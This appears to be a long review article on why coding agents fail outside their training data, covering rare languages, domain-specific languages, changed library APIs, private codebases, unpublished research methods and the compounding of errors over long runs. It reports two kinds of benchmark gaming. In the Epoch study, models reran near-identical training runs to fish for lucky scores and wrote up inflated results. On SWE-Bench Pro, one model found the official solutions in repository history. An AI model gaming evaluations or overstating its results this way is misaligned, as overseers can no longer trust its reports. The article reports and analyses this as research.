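Naming the language in the prompt helps only if the model has learned it. Cheng and colleagues asked for Cangjie in their prompts, but the models still substituted pieces of other languages for the parts of Cangjie they had not learned.

Cheng and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 4.8% to 50.4% by adding a summary of Cangjie's syntax, about 2,100 tokens long, to the prompt. The other five models gained between 22 and 37 percentage points. Retrieval helped less, with GPT-5 scoring 26% when given passages from the documentation and 34% when given samples of real Cangjie code. The retrieved text often had little to do with the task, or did not show the construct that the model went on to get wrong.

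Adding a correct Python solution to a prompt that already contained the syntax summary could lower accuracy. GPT-5's score on the single functions fell from 64% to 45% because it copied Python constructs that Cangjie doesn't allow.

GPT-5 did best as an agent, in the Codex harness, where it could read the documentation and run the compiler. It solved 67% of the tasks this way, and 77% when it also had the Python solution, so the extra attempts seem to have let it remove the Python constructs. But the agent used many tokens to fix syntax. On the single functions, ten independent attempts with the syntax summary used about an eighth as many tokens and included a correct program for 96% of tasks, compared with 85% for the agent. However, someone needs tests to tell which of the ten is correct.

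The Cangjie result is more encouraging than the one for Gleam, where even a tailored manual barely helped on the hard tasks. But GPT-5 is newer than the models in the Gleam experiments, and most of the Cangjie tasks are easier than McEval-Hard, so it is hard to say how much the syntax summary helped.

### Domain-specific languages

Writing in a domain-specific language requires knowledge of the subject as well as the notation. A model that describes an analogue circuit in perfect syntax still has to get the physics right. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 18 such languages, including Verilog for digital circuits, Terraform for cloud servers, Solidity for smart contracts and Lean for mathematical proofs.

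Each language had one check for whether its own tools, such as a compiler or parser, accepted the program, and another for whether the program did what the task asked. The second check could involve simulating a circuit or comparing database query results. On average, the tools accepted 31.37% of programs, but only 11.64% were correct.

The choice of language mattered much more than the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues modelled the score *y* of each model *m* in each language *d* as

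*y*(*d*, *m*) = μ + α(*d*) + β(*m*) + ε(*d*, *m*)

where μ is the overall average, α is how far a language's average lies above or below it, β is the same for a model, and ε is whatever is left. Differences among languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness and differences among models for 8%. The remaining 15% includes cases where a model did unusually well or badly in a particular language.

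Average scores for individual languages ranged from 47% in GDScript, a language for video games, to zero in three others. Across the 18 languages, DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model, averaged 18%, and the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 5%.

Zhou and colleagues left out the closed frontier models because of cost and because their versions keep changing, which makes results hard to reproduce. Five of the seven models they tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The 8% therefore describes differences among these models, and a wider selection could well give a larger figure. The scores are also weak evidence of what the best systems can do. The 77% does not measure the effect of scarce data, because the languages also differ in subject, task difficulty and how strict their checks are.

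Zhou and colleagues scored each language on four factors that might make it hard for models. The best predictor of correctness was "knowledge demand", which reflects how much specialist vocabulary and how many specialised functions a language's programs use. Models tended to do worse where it was higher (a correlation of −0.51). With only 18 languages, the 95% interval runs from −0.77 to almost zero, and the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing four factors. Resemblance to common languages had almost no value as a predictor of correctness.

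A language's resemblance to another can even mislead models. Verilog-A looks like Verilog but describes analogue circuits, in which voltages vary continuously. Models did well in Verilog, averaging 42%, and much worse in Verilog-A. Models also confused versions of the same language. When asked for SysML v2, a language for modelling engineering systems, they often wrote in the style of version 1, whose syntax is different. More version 1 code in the training data might make this mistake more likely.

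In Zhou and colleagues' tests on five of the harder languages, retrieving documentation or examples before the model wrote its program raised correctness by 8 percentage points on average. Letting the model revise its first attempt using feedback from the benchmark's evaluator, without any retrieved material, added less than 4 points. Doing both added 16, more than the two gains combined. Presumably an error message is of limited use when the model can't supply the right construct, and documentation alone doesn't identify the model's mistake. An agent on a real job may not get feedback as good as the evaluator's.

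### How much of this is hallucination

Cheng and colleagues come closest to an answer because they sorted failures by cause. Two language models labelled the first error in each failed program and agreed 99% of the time. The table gives the results for all six models working from an English description.

| First error in the program | Without help | With the syntax summary |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax from another language | 84% | 30% |
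| Missing or misused library function | 12% | 35% |
| Wrong type, or changing a fixed value | 3% | 16% |
| Same thing defined twice | 0% | 9% |
| Valid program, wrong result | 1% | 9% |
| Failed programs, out of 1,488 | 1,414 | 944 |

The share of failures due to hallucination depends on whether the term covers borrowed syntax. Library errors include calls to nonexistent functions, such as `substring` in Cangjie, and incorrect calls to real functions, which are ordinary code errors. At most 12% of the failures without help were hallucinations if borrowed syntax doesn't count, and at most 96% if it does. The debugger test leaves borrowed syntax unclassified, but for an agent the label matters less than whether the compiler accepts the code, and it rejects code with borrowed syntax.

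The 12% probably understates how often the models invented library functions. Each program has only one label, so a syntax error can hide an invented function further down. When the syntax summary removed most syntax errors, the number of programs labelled with library errors rose from about 175 to 327, or 22% of all attempts. GPT-4o fails only 9% of HumanEval tasks in Python for any reason. The models differ, and a third of the Cangjie tasks are harder than HumanEval, but the contrast still supports the first part of the claim, that models invent more where training data is scarce.

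The evidence is weaker for Racket, Julia and the other low-resource languages. Giagnorio and colleagues sorted failed programs into only two groups, those with syntax errors and those that crashed or failed a test. A call to an invented function is syntactically valid, so it falls into the second group along with faulty calculations. The results therefore don't show how often models invent functions in Racket.

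Models can also fail without inventing anything. In *DSL-Bench*, nearly two-thirds of the programs that the tools accepted were wrong. Behavior Tree XML, a format for controlling robots, is an extreme case. Its vocabulary is small and looks familiar, and models often produced files that the software accepted. Yet only 0.7% were correct, because the models put real components in the wrong order or left some out.

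Some tasks are also hard in any language. GPT-4o failed 22% of the McEval-Hard tasks in Python and 68% in Racket. If the tasks it failed in Python are too hard for it in any language, they account for about a third of its failures in Racket.

GPT-5, a newer model, showed the same pattern when it worked as an agent on the Cangjie classes. Its code compiled for 68% of these tasks but passed the tests for only 32%. When it had a Python solution to work from, its code compiled about as often (66%) but passed the tests for 58%. The Python code contains no information about Cangjie, so much of the original shortfall probably came from failing to work out what the class was supposed to do.

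## Unfamiliar libraries, private codebases and new methods

Most programmers use languages that are well covered in models' training data, unlike Gleam or Cangjie. Their work can still fall outside that data when it involves the latest release of a library, a company's own code, or an unpublished method. The model can write valid Python or Java in these cases, so the borrowed syntax that ruined most Cangjie programs should be rare. Errors come instead from missing or outdated facts about the library, codebase or method.

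### Functions as they used to be

pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, once had a function called `append` that added rows to a table. Its developers removed it in version 2.0, which came out in April 2023, and users now have to call `concat` instead. Code, tutorials and forum answers from before that date still contain `append`, and models learn from them. Because a model favours the likeliest continuation, it tends to write the old call until newer code outnumbers older code in its training data, which can take years. Even a model that has learned both names can't tell which one to use unless the prompt shows which version the project has installed.

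Whether an outdated call is a hallucination depends on the library version in use. `df.append(row)` is correct under pandas 1.3, but it is a hallucination by the debugger test under 2.0, because the function no longer exists and the only repair is to replace the call.

An agent that calls a removed function gets an error message. A *deprecated* function, one that still works but that its developers advise against using, produces a warning at most. A function can also change its behaviour while keeping its name. In version 0.22, the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in its random-forest models from 10 to 100, so the same line of code gave different results without an error.

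Models often call outdated functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that found deprecated-function rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the main factor in that study was how recent the model's training data was.

Recency can't be the whole explanation, though. *GitChameleon* (2024) has 116 Python problems, each requiring a particular version of a popular library. Most of those versions date from 2021 to 2023, and the benchmark's designers deliberately chose versions that models had already seen in training. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* reports that GPT-4o still solved only 39.9% of the problems with ten attempts at each. Some of the failures must be ordinary bugs, but GPT-4o also seems to have confused the versions. On VersiCode, a larger benchmark with 2,207 versions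 of 300 libraries, it scored more than 50 points lower than on standard tests.

A successor, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), gives the model a problem, some starter code and details of the libraries the solution must work with, then runs hidden tests on the answer. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that the best models of the time solved 48% to 51% of these problems. Current models are at least a generation newer and probably do better.

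A release that came out after training ended is a stricter test. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a benchmark made only of such cases, drawn from the 100 most downloaded Rust crates that had a new version in the previous six months. GPT-5.3, running in Codex, picked out the crates whose public functions had changed and wrote small projects that needed the changed functions. People then checked the resulting 30 projects. To pass, a model has to fill in about six missing function bodies per project. A benchmark like this stops testing unseen releases within a year or so, because the next models will have trained on the releases it covers.

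The obvious remedy is to show the model the current documentation. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared plain prompting with a system that retrieves documentation and checks the generated code against it. Across 300 tasks, the system reduced the count of deprecated libraries for all five models, including GPT-5, from between 49 and 102 per model to between 31 and 48. Because the system both retrieved documentation and checked code, these counts don't show how much retrieval alone helped. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites an earlier experiment in which retrieval raised success by up to 13.5% on Rust functions that the models had never seen. It also warns that a model may not follow documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training.

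An agent can usually open the installed library's source code and find a removed function's new name, so the removal should add only a few steps to its work. Changes that cause no error are more dangerous, because nothing prompts the agent to check the source code.

### Code that no model has trained on

If a model has trained on public code, its results on that code are a poor guide to how it will perform on a company's private code. It may remember the fix for a bug without being able to find one in unfamiliar code. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, after finding flawed tests and signs that models had trained on the material (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

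Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced a benchmark that allows a direct comparison. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 codebases, and 18 of those belong to start-ups that let the data company Scale AI use their private code. The agent has to fix a bug or add a feature. It succeeds if tests that used to fail now pass and tests that used to pass still do. The reference solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. There are 731 tasks in the public set and 276 in the private one. (Scale keeps the remaining 858 in reserve.)

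The first results, from 2025, are on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page. The table's latest private scores come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, which read them from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
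| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

Every model did worse on private code than on public code. The gap is within the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the other three recent models. People also cite larger gaps, such as a fall from 41.8% to 14.9% for GPT-5, but that figure compares a later run on public code, under looser limits, with an earlier run on private code.

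The best private score almost tripled, from 17.8% to 51.5%. Part of the gain may be due to the harness, which also changed between the two sets of runs. The four recent models' private scores were about 82% of their public scores, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 65% for GPT-5. Private scores rose along with public ones, which suggests that general improvement in models also helps on private code.

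It is unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. The private tasks may be harder. The public codebases all have copyleft licences, which discourage companies from training on the code but can't prevent it, so the public scores may also be too high. According to a March 2026 report described by Morph, the task files also included each codebase's full history, where an agent could find the official solution. In a check of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21%. The harness's maintainers closed the issue within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version of the harness produced the scores on its leaderboard.

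Other flaws may lower scores. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In one example from Morph, the written requirement contradicts the official test, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. A private score of 51.5% therefore doesn't mean that the agent was at fault in all of the other 48.5% of tasks.

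The private leaderboard doesn't include the newest models. Their developers publish scores, up to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but they use their own harnesses, which often raise scores by ten points or more.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a much smaller benchmark that tests newer models on private code. It has ten tasks from companies' production codebases, and each model attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. Ten tasks are too few to establish the models' exact ranking.

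In one Real-SWE task, invoices are going out without tax, and the agent must fix the problem. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of what the business does. The agent has to learn how the company's code represents all this, and a mistake would probably look like ordinary working code. The low scores don't show how much harder private code is than public code, because the benchmark has no public tasks for comparison and its instructions are brief.

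An agent may also ignore private code that it can see. Constantin (2026), in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, reports a test by DesignVerse, a company that sells a product for this problem. DesignVerse ran two popular coding agents on 15 private codebases, each 15 to 20 years old and over a million lines long, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. The agents used the firm's own components 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's product.

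This is a vendor's figure, and the product ran on a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the company information it supplies. DesignVerse also counted as failures both inventing a library or interface, which is hallucination, and choosing a public library when the firm had its own. Code that uses the public library may run perfectly well, but a bank could still have good reasons to reject it, for example if its own component keeps records that regulators require. The agents could have found the firm's components because they had access to the full repository, but they may have had no reason to search when they already knew a public component that would do.

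### Methods that nobody has published

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a method themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to devise a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

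On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and for the same training time it achieved 15%. Sol seems to have got this gain by adapting methods it already had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance. Suppose a technique does nothing, and each run's score varies by chance around the baseline, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the baseline, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points above, so anyone who sees only the best run will think the technique works.

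The reruns look more like cheating than a gap in knowledge. The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some of them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate. A claim that a useless technique improves a model still resembles the false claims about code that count as hallucination, and the effect on an employer is much the same, since a person has to check everything.

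Not knowing about SDPO explains only part of the models' shortfall. While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the test's highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. However, the test covered only one invention, and the models might have done better with another.

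In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used less clearly defined problems. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. The agent had six days for each question, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model, with further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

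Hallucination played little part in this. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. The only environment fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the harness. Before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper to the main agent, hallucinated or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five.

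The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In response, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

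Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness made nearly all of the same mistakes on one of the questions, so they aren't unique to one model.

### Karpathy and nanochat

Much of the argument about new code goes back to a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from scratch. He had written nearly all of it by hand. He said at the time, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that coding agents had been little help, perhaps because the code was too unlike what they had trained on. For example, Karpathy had written his own routine to keep several chips in sync, and the agents kept trying to bring back the standard one.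 They defaulted to a familiar method rather than inventing anything, much as the models in the Cangjie experiments fell back on Python.

His practice changed within months. In January 2026 he wrote that agents were producing most of his code, and that their mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to wrong assumptions that the agents made on the programmer's behalf and never checked.

That March he released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code for a small model based on nanochat, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the score improves and tries again. Kirgis and colleagues list it among experiments whose results a program can verify automatically. Within half a year, agents had gone from being unhelpful with this kind of code to improving it unattended. This was probably partly because the models were better. The task was also easier to check, since the agent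 had to lower one number rather than write an unusual program the way its author wanted. One programmer's experience proves little in general, but it does show that judgments about how well agents handle "code that has never been written before" can quickly go out of date.

### Does exact checking explain the difference?

New mathematics is also absent from the training data, and AI produced a great deal of it in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but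 that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

So a model can do correct and original work outside its training data. One explanation for the much better results in mathematics than in Epoch's test is that proofs can be checked exactly. A proof-checking language such as Lean rejects a proof that cites an invented theorem, just as a compiler rejects an invented function. It also rejects any gap in the reasoning, which a compiler doesn't do for ordinary programs. A Lean version of the local smoothing proof existed a day after the models found the proof. A wrong proof will fail however many times it is checked, while a thousand runs of a useless training technique will include some good scores by chance.

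Several results fit this explanation. Agents have beaten human baselines at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where a program can measure both the speed and the quality of the result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team as Kirgis and colleagues, predicts rapid progress wherever success is verifiable. But checking may favour some kinds of improvement over others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits people with the deep advances in a public contest of this type. One of these was Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights that cut training time by 21%. Four of the recent improvements are labelled as having AI contributions.

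A check alone isn't enough, however. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 models 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline and a validation script that the agent could run any number of times. A hidden test then scored the agent's progress on a scale from the baseline (0%) to a theoretically perfect result (100%). GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, averaged 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

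A perfect score is often unattainable, so 29.7% doesn't mean that the agent failed at 70% of the work. But the models could check their results and still did poorly, in part because they stopped early and tested the wrong ideas. Epoch's models could also measure their results, but in both cases the measurement was slow and imprecise. Each agent in Yi and Gosai's tasks had at most 12 hours on a high-end chip, which doesn't allow much pretraining, and a good validation score may not carry over to the hidden test. A check seems to help most when it is exact and fast enough to use thousands of times.

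The two kinds of work differ in more than checking. Mathematicians had long since stated the conjectures precisely, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an answer. A model can also search for a proof without waiting for experiments. Famous proofs are successes picked out afterwards, while Epoch chose its one target in advance. Selection can't explain a 98% score on FrontierMath, but it makes the open problems a poor guide to how often a model succeeds at something new. A fairer test of the effect of checking would give the same agents the same problems with and without an exact check.

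Software engineering falls between mathematics and open-ended research. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on FrontierMath, succeeded in about a third of its attempts on the private codebases in Real-SWE. Those tasks also have exact tests, but the agent doesn't see the ones that decide its score and has to work out what they require from a short request and the company's code. An agent at work is in a similar position. It can check whether the invoice program runs and passes any tests the company has written, but whether an exempt customer should pay no tax is a fact about the business.

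## How small error rates add up over many steps

A coding agent has to get many steps right in a row, about 35 on average in the runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed. The worry that hallucinations compound over a long run comes from simple arithmetic.

### A model without repair

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that nobody ever repairs an error. The chance of two correct steps in a row is *p* × *p*, and the chance of *n* correct steps is

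P(success) = *p*ⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, a 35-step run succeeds 70% of the time, and a 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time.

The formula also gives the horizon length, the number of steps a model can carry out before its chance of a flawless run falls below a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

horizon length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

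| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When *p*, the chance of completing each step correctly, is close to 1, the horizon at 50% success (the number of steps an agent can complete half the time) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the horizon ten times longer. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% divides the horizon by about 69, whatever the value of *p*. If a failure would do enough damage to require 99% success, an agent that completes 693-step tasks half the time is reliable enough only for tasks of about ten steps.

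### One formula, two conclusions

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula, with tokens in place of steps, to argue that the current type of language model is doomed. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun (2024) repeated the argument in lecture slides and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

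Taken literally, the argument requires models to be extremely accurate. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that an error rate of 1% per token would spoil half of all answers within about 70 tokens. A model that gets a 2,000-token program right half the time would need an error rate of about 0.035%. Either models are that accurate, or many errors do no lasting harm. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded part of this in a 2024 interview, when he called the independence of errors a strong assumption.

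Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, though the gain looks trivial on a test of short questions. Doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate, for example by raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%, so each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before. A chart of single-step accuracy would therefore seem to level off while the length of task the model can finish kept doubling. The research group METR has measured this kind of growth in task length on software tasks.

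At any fixed error rate per step, an agent will fail if the task is long enough, but the length of task it can complete (its horizon) can grow quickly as the error rate falls. Sinha and colleagues describe this sensitivity, which also means that a slightly higher error rate in an unfamiliar domain can shorten the horizon sharply. If an agent's accuracy per step is 99.9% in Python and 99% in a rare language, few benchmarks would detect the difference, yet its horizon in the rare language is 90% shorter.

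### Adding repair

The formula so far treats every error as fatal, but agents fix many of their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting harm. The lasting error rate per step is then *e*(1 − *r*), and

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If the agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the horizon becomes about 1/(1 − *r*) times longer, so it doubles if the agent repairs half of them and grows tenfold if it repairs 90%. The next table shows the chance of success over 100 steps, using made-up error and repair rates to illustrate the formula.

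| | Agent repairs 90% of errors | Agent repairs 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at 5% of steps | 61% | 8% |
| Errors at 10% of steps | 37% | 0.6% |

An unfamiliar domain could make an agent commit more errors and repair a smaller share of them, cutting its success rate from 61% to 0.6%. In this example, the drop in repairs matters more because it multiplies the lasting error rate by five, while the extra errors only double it.

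There is some reason to expect both changes. Models made far more errors in Cangjie than they make in Python. They may also be worse at repairing those errors. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, feedback on a failed program helped much less when the model had no documentation.

But *r* depends on the kind of error as well as on the agent. A call to an invented function usually stops the program as soon as the agent runs it, and the agent can then look for a real function. A wrong assumption about which customers pay tax produces no error message. In an unfamiliar domain, hallucinated names could therefore raise *e* a lot while adding little to the lasting error rate. Mistakes that produce no error message could add a lot to the lasting rate even if they raise *e* only slightly.

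The closest measurements of *r* come from desktop and web tasks, not from programming. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one repair took 78. The two sets of tasks were run with different models and harnesses, so the tasks themselves may not explain the gap in repair rates. On desktop tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44%.

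A 54.8% repair rate would roughly double an agent's horizon, which is useful but far less than the tenfold gain from a 90% repair rate.

Duan and colleagues also found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. The low figure for partial repair fits the formula, in which a single unrepaired error ruins a run. But about a fifth of the runs with unrepaired errors succeeded, so some errors evidently don't affect the outcome. The 60.0% isn't purely an effect of repair, because easy tasks probably make both repair and success more likely.

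Miranda suggests a different way to model repair, in which an agent that has gone wrong has a chance *q* of getting back on track at every later step. Over a long run, the agent goes off track as often as it returns. If *g* is the share of time it spends on track, then *g* × *e* = (1 − *g*) × *q*, and therefore

*g* = *q* / (*q* + *e*)

With *e* at 5% and *q* at 45%, the agent is on track 90% of the time, however long the run, so its chance of being on track at the end no longer falls towards zero. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results. Software work probably involves both recoverable and permanent errors. An agent can fix a failed import at any time before it hands over the code, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

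### A long task with nothing to plan or look up

Long tasks usually require planning and knowledge as well as careful execution, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs only execution, because the model is given both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of words, given one per turn. At every turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

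In the first experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per turn. The models rarely failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so most errors seem to have come from keeping track of the total while doing both. Larger models got through more turns without an error, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

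Accuracy also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant *p*. This may have happened because the prompt grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone reduced their accuracy little. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and this was true even of very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

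Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A likely explanation is that language models learn to produce plausible continuations of a text, and the most plausible continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Asking models to check their previous answers didn't reliably help, because they often made mistakes while checking. Removing old turns from the prompt did help. That works for a running total, since only the latest value matters, but an agent working on a codebase may need some of the earlier work that was removed.

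Reasoning models were largely unaffected. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the set-up removed the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt, so it reasoned afresh at each turn.

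Reasoning also let models do more additions in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably do more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better.

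Because most current coding agents use reasoning models, these results remove one reason to expect long runs to get steadily worse. They are weaker evidence about inherited errors, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. A reasoning model that makes no new mistakes still carries the old one forward. Similarly, a function that an agent misunderstood at step 10 remains in the code at step 100 unless something prompts the agent to look at it again.

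The task is also very artificial, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. It has one correct path, and a real agent would write a short program to do the sums. The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and, using subjective labels, estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a related problem in which agents running on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail.

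If failed attempts in the prompt make a model worse, an agent should do better when it restarts with an empty prompt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, supports this with figures from the company Verdent, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%, because all three would fail only 0.239³ (about 1.4%) of the time. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts that stayed in the prompt.

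This evidence is weak. Yang's model has two adjustable success rates, one for the first attempt and one for retries, and only two figures to match, so it was bound to fit. Another agent, USEagent, started each attempt afresh, yet it solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Yang attributes that gap to some tasks being harder than others. The same explanation could account for much of Verdent's shortfall.

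### Where the simple model fails

Differences in difficulty also distort predictions about a single run. Suppose an agent's accuracy per step is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent would complete about 90% of the easier tasks and 0.6% of the harder ones, or 45% overall. Applying the formula to its average accuracy of 97.45% gives only 7.6%. Using the average badly understates how often the agent succeeds and hides that nearly all the failures are on the harder tasks, which could be work in an unfamiliar language.

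Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that the assumption of independent errors is a useful baseline but not an established law. Some coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, which would not happen if errors at each step were independent of earlier steps. Failures also cluster at particular stages, for instance after an agent has found the right part of the code.

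In Vending-Bench, which tests models on running a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the context window filling up. Chen and colleagues conclude that long runs tend to end either well or disastrously, and that researchers can't yet predict which. A supervisor therefore can't rely on a gradual decline as a warning.

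The repair rate may not be constant either. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, which got 66% of the questions right, corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model, which got 94% right, corrected only 16.7%. Possibly the errors a strong model still makes lie deeper in its reasoning and are harder to correct without outside help. This pattern may not apply to agents, which receive error messages and other feedback. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, the newer Claude model repaired more of its errors than the older one.

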